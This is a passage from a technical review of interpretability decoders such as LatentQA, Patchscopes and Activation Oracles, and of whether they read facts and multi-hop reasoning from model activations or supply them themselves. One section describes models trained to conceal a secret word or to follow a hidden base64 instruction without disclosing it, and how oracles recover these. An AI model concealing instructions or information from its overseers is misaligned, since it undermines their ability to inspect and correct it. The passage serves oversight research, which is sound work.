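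In the test, the inspected model processed only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder completed a phrase such as "The favorite sport of x". The researchers used an untrained Patchscope and a LatentQA decoder, neither of which had learned anything about these people. For comparison, an ordinary Llama model received the same words as text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for countries and, in brackets, the average over all six attributes.

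| Method | Natural | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 36 (15) | 2 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Patchscopes | 17 (23) | 9 (12) | 0 (0) |
| LatentQA decoder | 72 (33) | 3 (4) | 0 (0) |

The LatentQA decoder scored 72% on natural countries, but 3% once the attributes no longer matched the names. With Ministral as both inspected model and decoder, the score fell from 100% to 1%. On its own, the 72% could be mistaken for a successful reading of the inspected model's knowledge, especially as the text-only model did much worse. However, the 20-token limit again counted against the text-only model's longer replies.

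Patchscopes did better on shuffled sports and board games than on the other attributes, but, as described earlier, repeated guessing without activations did nearly as well.

Li and colleagues also scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled model against the original, natural attributes. The LatentQA decoder gave the natural country in 94% of cases and the country that the inspected model had learned in 3%. Across all six attributes, the averages were 40% and 4%. Fine-tuning had taught the inspected model that Mohammad Aziz came from France, but the decoder was therefore much more likely to place him in Pakistan. The decoder also named the natural countries more often here (94%) than when the inspected model had learned those countries (72%).

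Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder relies on its own world knowledge, but the decoder may instead be reading the answer from the activation. The inspected model began as an ordinary Llama model, so it too associated the name with Pakistan before fine-tuning, and attribute enrichment may still add that association to the activation on "Aziz". The result clearly shows that the decoder didn't report what fine-tuning had taught the inspected model, but it is weaker evidence that the answer came from the decoder's weights.

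The fantasy version avoids this difficulty, because no model had any prior association with Gravos Brixuna. The decoders named none of the new facts, although the inspected model had learned them fairly well. That model's accuracy on direct prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres.

This zero could have several causes. The inspected model may retrieve a person's favourite sport only when its prompt asks about sport, in which case the activation on the name in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" wouldn't contain it. The answers are also unfamiliar words, and even if the activation contained "Zephyrball", a decoder might be unable to produce a word it had never seen. The zero therefore shows that these decoders couldn't report the facts, but not that the activations contained them.

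### A decoder that knows more than the inspected model

Li and colleagues next gave the decoder knowledge of the fantasy world. They made a larger dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. The inspected model learned about all 200. The decoder learned about 160 of them before its LatentQA training, and the researchers tested it on the other 40. It had therefore seen the possible answers, including words like "Zephyrball", but had not learned which ones applied to those 40.

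They then replaced the inspected model with an ordinary Llama model that had no information about the fantasy world. Its activations could not contain these facts, so a decoder that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero. The table gives the LatentQA decoder's scores in both experiments and those of a linear probe trained on the original model's activations for the same 160 people.

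| Attribute | Decoder, inspected model knows the facts | Decoder, inspected model does not | Linear probe, inspected model knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| Food | 25% | 45% | 38% |
| Drink | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Music genre | 23% | 23% | 20% |
| Sport | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| Board game | 28% | 28% | 20% |
| Average | 24% | 27% | 25% |

The decoder did no better when the inspected model contained the facts. Neither did Patchscopes, which averaged 35% with that model and 37% with the one that lacked them. With only 40 people in the test, one more correct answer adds 2.5 percentage points to an attribute's score, so the small differences between the averages mean little.

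Chance could account for much of these scores. With ten equally common values, a single guess is right 10% of the time. Guessing works better when there are fewer values, or when some are much more common than others and the decoder has learned which. Patchscopes also gets 32 attempts, and 32 independent guesses among ten equally likely values would include a correct one about 97% of the time. Its attempts aren't independent, but a score of 35% still isn't evidence that it reads the value from the activations.

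The interpretation of the 27% also depends on which people the second experiment used. Li and colleagues describe these people's names as known to the decoder, but they also say they kept their standard evaluation. If they tested the 40 people left out of the decoder's training, neither model had the facts, and the decoder could only guess from the values it had learned. If they tested the other 160, the decoder did have the facts. Before its LatentQA training, it could complete about 69% of these people's attributes when prompted in text, so a score of 27% would mean that it failed to use most of those facts in its answers.

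In both cases, the decoder produced fantasy facts that the inspected model didn't have. This is strong evidence that decoders can make up answers, but weaker evidence that this decoder recalled what it had learned about a particular person.

The scores may also be low because the activations on these names contain little about the attributes in a readable form. A linear probe has no knowledge beyond its training examples, and Li and colleagues consider its answers more likely to come from the activations. But the probe averaged only 25%, which may not be far above what it could achieve by favouring common values. For countries, the inspected model gave the right answer only 20% of the time when prompted directly, so there was little for any decoder to find.

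### Teaching one model or both

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied which model had learned the shuffled facts. The decoder prompt listed names with short descriptions, as in the test on Diana, Princess of Wales. They inserted each activation from the first ten layers at the same layer it came from.

| Inspected model knows the shuffled facts | Decoder knows them | Correct answers, by layer |
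|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1–3% |
| Yes | No | 2–3% |
| Yes | Yes | 19–35% |

Teaching the facts to only the inspected model barely changed the score, but teaching them to the decoder as well raised it considerably. The decoder's knowledge was therefore necessary for success. The results don't show whether it was also sufficient, because the researchers don't report scores for the fourth combination, in which only the decoder knows the facts.

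As in the attribute extraction tests, success in early layers is consistent with the decoder retrieving the facts from its own knowledge. Accuracy peaked at layer 5 and fell to 19% by layer 9. If the inspected model had been adding the attributes over these layers and the decoder had only been reading them, accuracy should have been higher in the later layers.

### Activation Oracles on PersonaQA

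Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their more broadly trained decoders could do better. The original PersonaQA wasn't public, so they built their own shuffled version with guidance from its creators. It has 100 people and 500 texts about each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B on it, then read the fine-tuned models with decoders trained only on the unmodified models, so the decoders could not have learned the shuffled facts in training.

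When asked questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", the oracles for these three models were right about 14% of the time. The untrained models, used as decoders in the same way, scored about 5%. Performance on the open models improved as the researchers added more kinds of training data. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, and its score varied little between training mixtures.

Guessing is a less likely explanation here, since many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people. Always guessing one of these values would be right 3 to 5% of the time, though guessing a more common value would be right more often. Part of the improvement from 5 to 14% may also come from the oracles' training in answering questions directly. The cleanest baseline would be to have the same oracle read the same names from the original model, whose activations can't contain the shuffled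 facts. Still, the result is some evidence that the oracles read facts they hadn't learned themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues also checked how well the inspected models knew the facts. The models were more than 80% accurate on open questions like those in the training texts, but only about 55% accurate on yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where chance is 50%. The researchers suggest the activations may not robustly represent the facts, which would limit any decoder.

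The oracles for Llama and Qwen answered the yes-or-no questions better than the inspected models did. The oracles' own knowledge can't explain this, because only the inspected models had learned the shuffled facts. An oracle could have read Maria Silva's sport from the activation and compared it with the sport in the question. Its answer would then combine privileged information (her sport) with decoder composition (the comparison).

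### Secret words

The strongest evidence that decoders can read information they don't already know from a model's activations comes from models trained to conceal a word. In the version Karvonen and colleagues used, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to hint at a different word, such as "gold" or "cloud", without stating it. The word never appeared in the training data, so each copy had to infer it from the hints. To keep the secret word from dominating the activations, 90% of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversations.

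The researchers gave every copy the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked the oracle for the secret word. The prompt doesn't contain the word, and the oracle was trained only on the original Gemma. So apart from lucky guesses, the 21% accuracy mentioned earlier must depend on the activations.

The score also depended on which activations the oracle received. A decoder trained only on the LatentQA data had an accuracy of 4.4% with the activations of the whole prompt, and 21.6% with only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. A researcher who doesn't know the secret can't tell in advance which position will work best.

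A free-text reply may also reveal less than the oracle has extracted. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles based on Qwen and Gemma models. Listing possible words in advance and having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy on all four oracles and separated correct from incorrect answers most reliably. This method requires the right word to be on the list, and a short list makes lucky guesses more likely.

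The natural language autoencoders that Torrielli and colleagues tested named the secret word in their descriptions 14 to 27% of the time, without being asked about secrets. That rate covers all token positions, not only those with identical text.

One likely reason decoders succeed here but failed on the fantasy version of PersonaQA is that "moon" is a familiar concept. The original model already represents it, and a decoder trained on that model can put it into words. The decoder only has to recognise the concept in the activation; it doesn't need to know that the concept is the secret. "Zephyrball" means nothing to a decoder that hasn't learned the word. The secret is also relevant throughout the conversation in which the model is hiding it, while the inspected model may retrieve Gravos Brixuna's favourite sport only when a question calls for it.

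Decoders can also detect broader effects of fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompt. This removes much of what the models have in common. When the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the oracle could identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the difference. An automated investigator using the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which corresponds to finding the subject but not recognising that the advice was harmful. Bauer and colleagues' improvement from inserting five neighbouring layers together was largest on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with the original.

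### From stored facts to inferences

These experiments show that decoders can obtain some privileged information, at least when that information is a familiar word or a general trait. But in most cases the inspected model only had to retrieve something it had stored during fine-tuning. The copies of Gemma had to infer their secret words from hints, but they did so during training.

Another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests involves some processing of the prompt. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that receives a hidden instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few other symbols. The model follows the instruction but doesn't disclose it. The oracle stated the instruction correctly in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method.

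The inspected model must decode the instruction to follow it, so the oracle may be reading the decoded instruction from the activations. But the coded instruction is part of the source prompt, and the oracle is a copy of a large language model, so it might recover the coded string from the activations and decode it itself. This test is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the Visual Basic question.

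Li and colleagues came closer to testing an inference with a reversed form of PersonaQA. The source prompt listed a person's country, hobby and favourite things, and ended with "Their name is". The inspected model had learned the shuffled attributes, so it could identify the person from them. The decoder had learned the natural attributes and would have associated the same description with the wrong people.

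The researchers took activations from layers 20 to 31 and inserted each one at the same layer of the decoder. The decoder never produced the full name, but it produced part of it in 3% of cases at layer 20 and 14% at the last two layers. When the decoder had also learned the shuffled attributes, it gave the full name in 15 to 19% of cases and part of it in about 25%.

The partial names are probably a real but limited reading of something the inspected model had computed. That model was about to write the person's first name, and by the last layers its activation contained the prediction. Li and colleagues point out that the logit lens could show this prediction directly. The decoder could pass on the upcoming word, but it couldn't report the person's full identity unless it had learned the relevant facts itself. Identifying someone from a list of attributes also differs from chaining two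 facts through an unstated bridge entity. A knowledge conflict test of such chaining would need a two-hop question for which the two models store different versions of one of the facts.

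## What patching studies show about two-hop reasoning inside a model

Most of the evidence about how models chain two facts through an unstated bridge entity comes from patching studies. Some of these studies use a generative decoder to read the bridge entity or the answer, so the decoder may have done part of the reasoning they report. Others measure the inspected model's own output, or use a reader too simple to make a hop.

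### Decoding the bridge entity and the answer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer. They tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. For each model, they removed the questions it still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), because it might be answering them without chaining facts.

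They then formed two groups of questions for each model. In one group, the model answered both the full question and the first hop correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full question wrong. Each group had between 172 and 656 questions.

The decoder was a copy of the inspected model with no extra training. Its prompt gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, so that the decoder would name and describe whatever the inserted activation represented. The researchers took activations from the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and from the last token of the question ("is"). They inserted the activation from every layer at every decoder layer and sampled three replies each time. An entity counted as decoded if any reply named it. For a 32-layer model, this gives about 3,000 replies per token.

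The table shows how often the decoder named the bridge entity from "Imagine" and the answer from "is". The last column gives the average layer at which each first became decodable for the questions the model answered correctly.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity decoded: model right / wrong | Answer decoded: model right / wrong | Average first layer: bridge / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% / 41% | 73% / 47% | 8.9 / 16.2 |
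| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% / 48% | 71% / 33% | 7.7 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% / 46% | 74% / 40% | 8.9 / 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% / 57% | 86% / 50% | 27.1 / 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% / 78% | 80% / 65% | 5.4 / 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% / 61% | 77% / 52% | 5.0 / 13.5 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the model's early layers find the bridge entity at "Imagine", its middle layers carry the information to the last token, and its later layers find the answer there.

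### Answers decoded from failed questions

For 33 to 65% of the questions that the model got wrong, the decoder produced the right answer from the last token. One explanation is that the model's middle layers may have added the right answer, such as Yoko Ono, to the activation, and later layers then overwrote it or favoured another candidate. If so, the decoder revealed an inference that the model made but did not output.

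The other explanation is that the activation held only John Lennon and the relation "spouse of", and the decoder inferred the answer from them. The decoder could probably do this, because it was a copy of the model, and the researchers had kept only failed questions whose separate hops the model could answer.

The decoder prompt doesn't mention spouses, but it doesn't need to when the activation comes from the last token. At that point the inspected model is about to predict the word after "is", so the activation already contains the information that a spouse should come next. Because the decoder prompt ends at the placeholder, the decoder's remaining layers also predict a next word from this activation, much as the inspected model's own layers would have.

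Sampling could also account for some of the decoder's successes. The researchers judged the model by its single most probable answer but let the decoder sample thousands of replies. If the model ranked the right answer second, that would count as a failure for the model but probably as a success for the decoder. If the decoder were only guessing, its success rates would be similar on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, but they differ by 15 to 38 percentage points. The activations therefore matter, but the gap doesn't show how many of the decoder's successes on questions the model failed were lucky guesses.

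### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that the model often fails because it finds the bridge entity too late. The few layers that remain may not store the fact needed for the second hop, even if earlier layers do. They tested this with *back-patching*. They ran the model on a question, saved an activation, and ran the same question again with that activation inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. The model then continued as usual and gave its most probable answer.

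Suppose a 32-layer model's activation is saved after layer 20 and inserted after layer 5. It then passes through layers 6 to 20 a second time, followed by the remaining 12. In total, it passes through 20 + 27 = 47 layers, the same number as for the LatentQA decoder on Llama-3-8B.

Biran and colleagues repaired 32 to 66% of the failed questions by back-patching at the end of the first hop, and 36 to 62% by back-patching at the last token. These are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. They acknowledge that the method isn't a practical way to get answers, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

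Extra computation may not explain every repair, because a patch can also disturb the model enough that a correct second choice replaces a wrong first choice. But at the last token in LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches mostly moved activations from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the model needs additional layers.

Back-patching shows that an activation can lead to the right answer in a second run even though it didn't in the first. Many decoders, including Activation Oracles, also put activations through extra computation, as does the Patchscopes procedure in this study whenever it inserts an activation below the layer it came from. When a decoder correctly answers a question that the inspected model got wrong, this extra computation may fully explain the difference.

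The success rates at the last token of failed questions are similar in the two experiments:

| Model | Decoder names the answer | Back-patching repairs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 47% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 33% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 40% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 50% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 65% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 52% | 62% |

Extra computation is a good explanation for the decoder's answers if largely the same questions succeed in both experiments, but similar totals don't establish that they do. Even if they do, some of the activations might already have contained the answer, since back-patching could also recover an answer that the model had found and then lost.

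### The layer at which a model completes a hop

Extra computation in the decoder also affects claims about timing. At a given token, let $p$ be the first layer whose activation contains enough for the decoder to derive the answer, and let $a$ be the first layer whose activation represents the answer itself. Let $d$ be the first layer from which the decoder produces it. If the decoder never guesses and never misses an answer that is present, then

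$$p \le d \le a$$

A decoder that can only put an activation's content into words gives $d = a$. A decoder that can also complete the reasoning gives a smaller value, down to $d = p$. For example, suppose the bridge entity and the relation reach the last token by layer 14 ($p = 14$) and the model computes the answer by layer 24 ($a = 24$). A decoder that can complete the second hop itself would first succeed at layer 14, and a researcher might conclude that the model had completed that hop ten layers before it did. Real decoders also guess, which lowers $d$, and miss information in the activation, which raises it.

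*Hopping Too Late* includes a measurement that uses no decoder layers. Biran and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the updates that each layer's attention and MLP parts add at the last token, and looked for the first update whose top token was the model's eventual answer. In correctly answered questions, this update came on average 6 to 26 layers after the decoder first succeeded, even when taking the earlier of the attention and MLP updates. In LLaMA 2 7B, the decoder first succeeded at layer 16.2 on average, and the first such updates came at about layer 25.

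The gap may mean that the decoder completed the second hop before the model did, or that the model represented the answer for several layers in a form the output matrix can't read. The averages also cover different sets of questions, because each includes only those on which its method succeeded.

The order in which the entities become decodable is weaker evidence for sequential reasoning than it seems. The last token contains nothing about "Imagine" until attention brings it there, and Biran and colleagues found that this mostly happens in the middle layers. A decoder that did all the reasoning itself would therefore also succeed at later layers for the last token than for "Imagine". They got better evidence that the last token depends on the first hop by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the model's output changed. But this doesn't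 show whether the last token received "John Lennon" or only "the performer of Imagine".

The layers at which the bridge entity becomes decodable only modestly support the idea that the first hop happens late in failed questions. In four of the six models, the entity became decodable later for failed questions than for correctly answered ones, by at most three layers in the 32-layer models. In the other two, it became decodable slightly earlier. Back-patching provides stronger evidence for a late first hop.

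In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same decoding procedure to questions with up to four hops and found a different order. On four-hop questions in Llama-3-8B, the final answer first became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became decodable at the subject, at layer 5.6. At the last token, the whole chain became decodable in reverse order. After the answer came the third bridge entity at layer 6.1 on average, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

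Liu and colleagues propose that a model's early layers recall many related facts at once, including facts from later hops, and that later layers select among them. On this account, the model doesn't work through the hops one by one. The same figures could partly reflect the decoder. If final answers are easier to guess than bridge entities, lucky guesses will most lower the average layer at which final answers are first decoded. Because replies based on early layers are noisy, the researchers filtered them by similarity, and the reversal on four-hop questions in Llama-3-8B remained. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so their results don't directly contradict those of Biran and colleagues. But the order of hops in both studies is based on when a decoder first succeeds, which may differ from when the model completes each hop.

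### Reading the bridge entity with a neutral prompt

The decoder has less opportunity to combine the hops itself when a neutral prompt is used to decode the bridge entity than when the prompt requests the final answer. A prompt such as "The spouse of x" would require the decoder to perform the second hop, as in the experiment where Patchscopes repaired two-hop answers. The neutral prompt with Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung elicits only a name and a description. If the decoder outputs "John Lennon" for the activation on "Imagine", it can have supplied at most the first hop.

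Whether it supplied that hop is still uncertain. The activation may contain the song and the relation "performer of", and the decoder can work out the name from those. The name could also come from attribute enrichment.

In LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity was readable in two groups of cases. In the first, the activations came from early layers, and the decoder still had layers left to process them. In the second, the activations came from late layers, and decoding worked almost only when the researchers inserted them after the decoder's last layer. Only the output matrix was applied after that point, so the decoder can't have made the hop. Biran and colleagues regard the early successes as an advantage of Patchscopes, since the output matrix alone would have missed them. But the early cases are also the ones where the decoder could most easily have made the hop itself.

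*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) combines a decoder with a comparison between prompts. Its aim is to find the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that carry the bridge entity to the answer. The researchers measure each head's importance $I$ in three conditions: when the model has to name the bridge entity (FH), when it has to answer the two-hop question (TH), and when the prompt supplies the bridge entity (SH). They combine these as

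$$\mathrm{BRS}(h) = z(I_{FH}) + z(I_{TH}) - z(I_{SH})$$

where $z$ puts the three measurements on a common scale. A head scores highly if it matters when the model must find the bridge entity and matters little when the prompt provides it. This comparison needs no decoder.

High-scoring heads must also pass a decoding test. The researchers insert the activation of the head's layer into a neutral prompt, and the bridge entity must appear somewhere in the reply. For a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, the decoder wrote "Australia", which the researchers describe as direct evidence that the head encodes the bridge entity. But Laver's nationality is the kind of fact that enrichment would add to his name, and a decoder that recognised him could also supply it, so the comparison between conditions is better evidence than the decoded word.

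### Measuring recall without a decoder

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested both hops without generating text from a second run. They tested three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

They measured how strongly the model recalls the bridge entity by applying its output matrix to the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'":

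$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell}(e) = \log \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\right)_{e^{(0)}}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $e^{(0)}$ is the first token of the entity's name. The score is the log probability the model would assign to "Stevie" if layer $\ell$ were its last. This reader has no layers that could look up who sang the song.

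The researchers then changed the prompt and checked whether the score fell. In one version they changed the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'". In the other they kept the song and changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second change directly controls for enrichment, in which the model adds Stevie Wonder to the activation merely because the song's title is in the prompt. If that were happening, the original relation should not score consistently higher than the changed one.

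At the best layer, when the song changed, the original prompt gave the higher score in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the relation changed, the figures were 63% and 76%. Chance is 50%. The models therefore often take the first hop in response to the relation. But the measure counts how often the score rises, not by how much, so the bridge entity could still be far down the list of candidates.

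For the second hop, Yang and colleagues intervened on the model. They shifted the activation slightly in the direction that most increases recall of the bridge entity:

$$\hat{x}^{\ell}(\alpha) = x^{\ell} + \alpha \nabla_{x^{\ell}} \mathrm{EntRec}(x^{\ell})$$

They then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If so, the model is using its recall of Stevie Wonder to answer. The predictions became more similar in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again compared with 50% by chance.

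Both tests succeeded together in at most 46% of cases for the smallest model, where chance is 25%. The evidence is therefore substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. Results varied widely between types of question, with strong evidence for the complete chain in the most favourable 23% of types. The researchers note that they examined one layer at a time and may have missed reasoning spread over several layers.

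### Questions without shortcuts

A correct answer also shows that a model combined two facts if the model could hardly have reached it any other way. Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset of 7,232 questions meant to meet this condition for *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). They searched about 4.8 billion documents and excluded every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. They also excluded questions that a model could answer without the subject, and answers in which it wrote the bridge entity first.

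They then measured how often a model that knew both facts could answer the two-hop question immediately. The two best of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 8.4% and 7.6%. They scored 83% and 85% when the bridge entity was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is based", but only 7% and 6% when it was a year, as in a question about who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born. GPT-4o scored 93% overall when it wrote out its reasoning.

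These correct answers are good evidence of composition in the inspected model, because no decoder was involved and the filters make memorised associations unlikely. Excluding questions whose subject and answer appeared together in Google Search results caused a relative drop of only about 3% in scores on country questions. Scores on similar questions without the filters were about three times as high, so studies that ignore shortcuts can greatly overestimate silent reasoning.

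Because OLMo 7B's training text is public, the researchers could check all of it for shortcuts. They found 110 cases in which the model learned both facts, never saw the subject and answer together in one training sequence, and was unlikely to be guessing. In 13 of these cases, the model answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those 13, it began to do so only after it had learned both facts.

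The low scores on year questions are useful for judging decoders. Models of this kind know the separate facts but rarely combine them without writing out their reasoning. If a decoder often answered year questions correctly from these models' activations, it would probably be combining the facts itself.

In a supplementary test, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used a decoder on activations from Mistral 7B at the end of phrases such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". They replaced Syria in the standard prompt with the video game StarCraft, because an example about a country might bias the decoder towards countries. The decoder named country bridges more often than year bridges, and the models also did better on questions with country bridges.

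They treat the decoding rate as a lower bound on how often the model represents the bridge entity, which holds only if the decoder doesn't add that entity itself. The difference between countries and years is some evidence against the decoder combining the facts itself. Mistral knew the separate facts in both groups, so a decoder that simply looked them up might have done equally well on both. However, a prompt that describes a game, an actor and a company may be poorly suited to producing years.

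### Where the second hop reads the bridge entity

Another way to study the second hop is to give the model the bridge entity and see where the model can use it. Shi (2026) did this in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* to find out why models fine-tuned on a new fact can repeat it but often can't combine it with other facts.

Shi asked the model questions such as "Who is the head of state of the country of citizenship of [person]?" Shi took the representation of the bridge, the country, from a neutral sentence that names it directly, "This is about Japan". Shi then inserted this activation at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]", one layer at a time, and recorded the model's ordinary answer.

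| Model | No insertion | Best insertion | Country named in the question | Layers where insertion works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

Insertion in later layers helped much less. Shi concludes that the second hop takes in its bridge entity within a range of layers, the *reading window*. An entity that arrives too late helps little, which fits the explanation Biran and colleagues gave for failed questions.

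Shi looked for the end of the window by taking questions the models answered correctly and blocking all later tokens from attending to the bridge position from a chosen layer onwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the answers stayed correct when the blocking began at layer 24 and 86% when it began at layer 22. Blocking from early layers eliminated only 40 to 48% of the correct answers across the three models, so the models may have answered many of these questions through shortcuts or from information at other positions.

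The insertion experiment shows that a model can use a bridge entity that a researcher supplies, but it doesn't show that the model normally finds the entity itself. The attention cuts apply to ordinary runs, but they show only that the later tokens need something from the bridge position, which could be the name of the country or the description that identifies it.

Shi's strongest evidence that the content of the bridge activation matters comes from models with edited facts. After fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-7B a new first fact, the model answered only 21 to 28% of the two-hop questions correctly, depending on the training method. Replacing the bridge activation with a representation of the new entity raised this to 54 or 55%. Using a representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% in any of the three models. The answer therefore depended on which entity the activation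 represented, and only the inspected model's own layers carried out the second hop.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about simple readers such as the output matrix. In tests on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knows, the matrix ranked the correct entity among its top ten tokens in 78% of cases at the position where the model states the entity. At the bridge position, it did so in at most 0.1% of cases across layers 8 to 26. Shi's explanation is that models store many facts as words to output, while the second hop needs an entity it can read as input. But a bridge entity can also be present in a form that the output matrix doesn't detect, so failing to find it this way doesn't show that the model skipped the first hop.

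### Small models trained on two-hop questions

Researchers can control the facts completely by training small models on invented entities. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on single facts and some two-hop combinations. They used the output matrix to read the model's layers and found that the bridge entity emerged by layer 5 and the answer rose only after that.

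They then replaced the bridge activation at layer 5 with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. To make sure the answer wasn't already present at the second relation, they also replaced the activation there with one from a question with a different answer. A correct answer after both replacements must therefore depend on the inserted bridge activation. The rate of such correct answers rose during training along with the model's accuracy on new two-hop questions. Replacing the bridge activation with random noise lowered accuracy.

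The model still failed on two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own, never as the second half of a question. It could recall both facts, and its lower layers represented the bridge entity, but its upper layers hadn't learned to apply the second relation to that representation. A decoder may therefore correctly read a bridge entity that the inspected model doesn't use to reach an answer.

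Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, took the activation in which a small model had represented the bridge entity and inserted it as the input for the second hop. On combinations unlike those in training, the model never produced the answer. To fix this, they added training examples in which the model repeats an entity, which teaches it to treat an entity it has inferred like one it has read.

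This result also means that decoder composition has a limit, because a decoder may know a fact and still be unable to apply it to an inserted activation. The limit probably matters less for large models, which, according to Lin and colleagues, can easily treat the two forms of an entity as the same.

Yao and colleagues probed small models that had learned to answer questions with up to four hops. The activation on the last token contained information about every bridge entity, with earlier hops in lower layers and later hops in higher ones. This is the order expected from step-by-step reasoning, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse in Llama-3-8B. Yao's models were trained specifically on multi-hop questions, so they may not work like general language models.

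### The Activation Oracle demonstration

Karvonen and colleagues released a public demonstration of their Activation Oracles in which users can watch an oracle trace multi-hop reasoning step by step. They present it as an illustration and give no success rate or control for it. Their quantitative tests measure other abilities.

An oracle's answers can seem to trace the inspected model's reasoning from token to token even if the oracle does all the reasoning itself. Suppose a user questions an oracle about each token of "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic". The oracle might describe a chief executive at first and name Microsoft or Nadella only at the end. A person reading the phrase one word at a time would give the same sequence of answers, because the words that identify the company come last.

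Karvonen and colleagues recognise the general problem. In their example, a model has encoded several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict such traits might make that inference itself.

### Trained adapters that name bridge entities

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, report a much larger test. Their decoder is an exact copy of the inspected model, with no change to its weights. They train only a small *adapter*, a function that converts an activation into a vector that the decoder can interpret:

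$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector of the same length as $h$. The adapter was trained on activations for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, each paired with short descriptions of the topic. Before the decoder's first layer, the adapter's output replaces a placeholder in a prompt that asks what the activation means.

The researchers took two-hop prompts from the dataset of Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". They kept the 5,546 prompts for which Llama-3.1-8B could name the bridge entity (Plato in this example) when asked and could give the final answer immediately. They then sampled 500 of these and generated ten descriptions for every layer and token. The bridge entity appeared in at least one description for 455 prompts (91%) with a trained adapter and for 282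 (56%) without one.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of its many descriptions mentions the bridge entity. A 12-token prompt yields 32 × 12 × 10 = 3,840 descriptions. If these were independent, a 1-in-1,600 chance per description of mentioning the entity would be enough to reach 91%. The actual rate was much higher. Among the prompts on which both methods succeeded, the trained adapter's descriptions named the bridge entity 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the untrained method. The 91% is therefore unlikely to be mostly luck, but it doesn't mean that a typical description is right.

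Pepper and colleagues also compared the adapter with linear probes, one for each layer. At the best layer, the adapter found the bridge entity for 73% of prompts and the probe for 67%. Across all layers and tokens, the figures were 91% and 86%. The probes' accuracy suggests that a simple decoder can recover much of the same information. However, a linear probe can learn associations between works and authors from its own training data, so this comparison doesn't rule out that the decoder made the hop.

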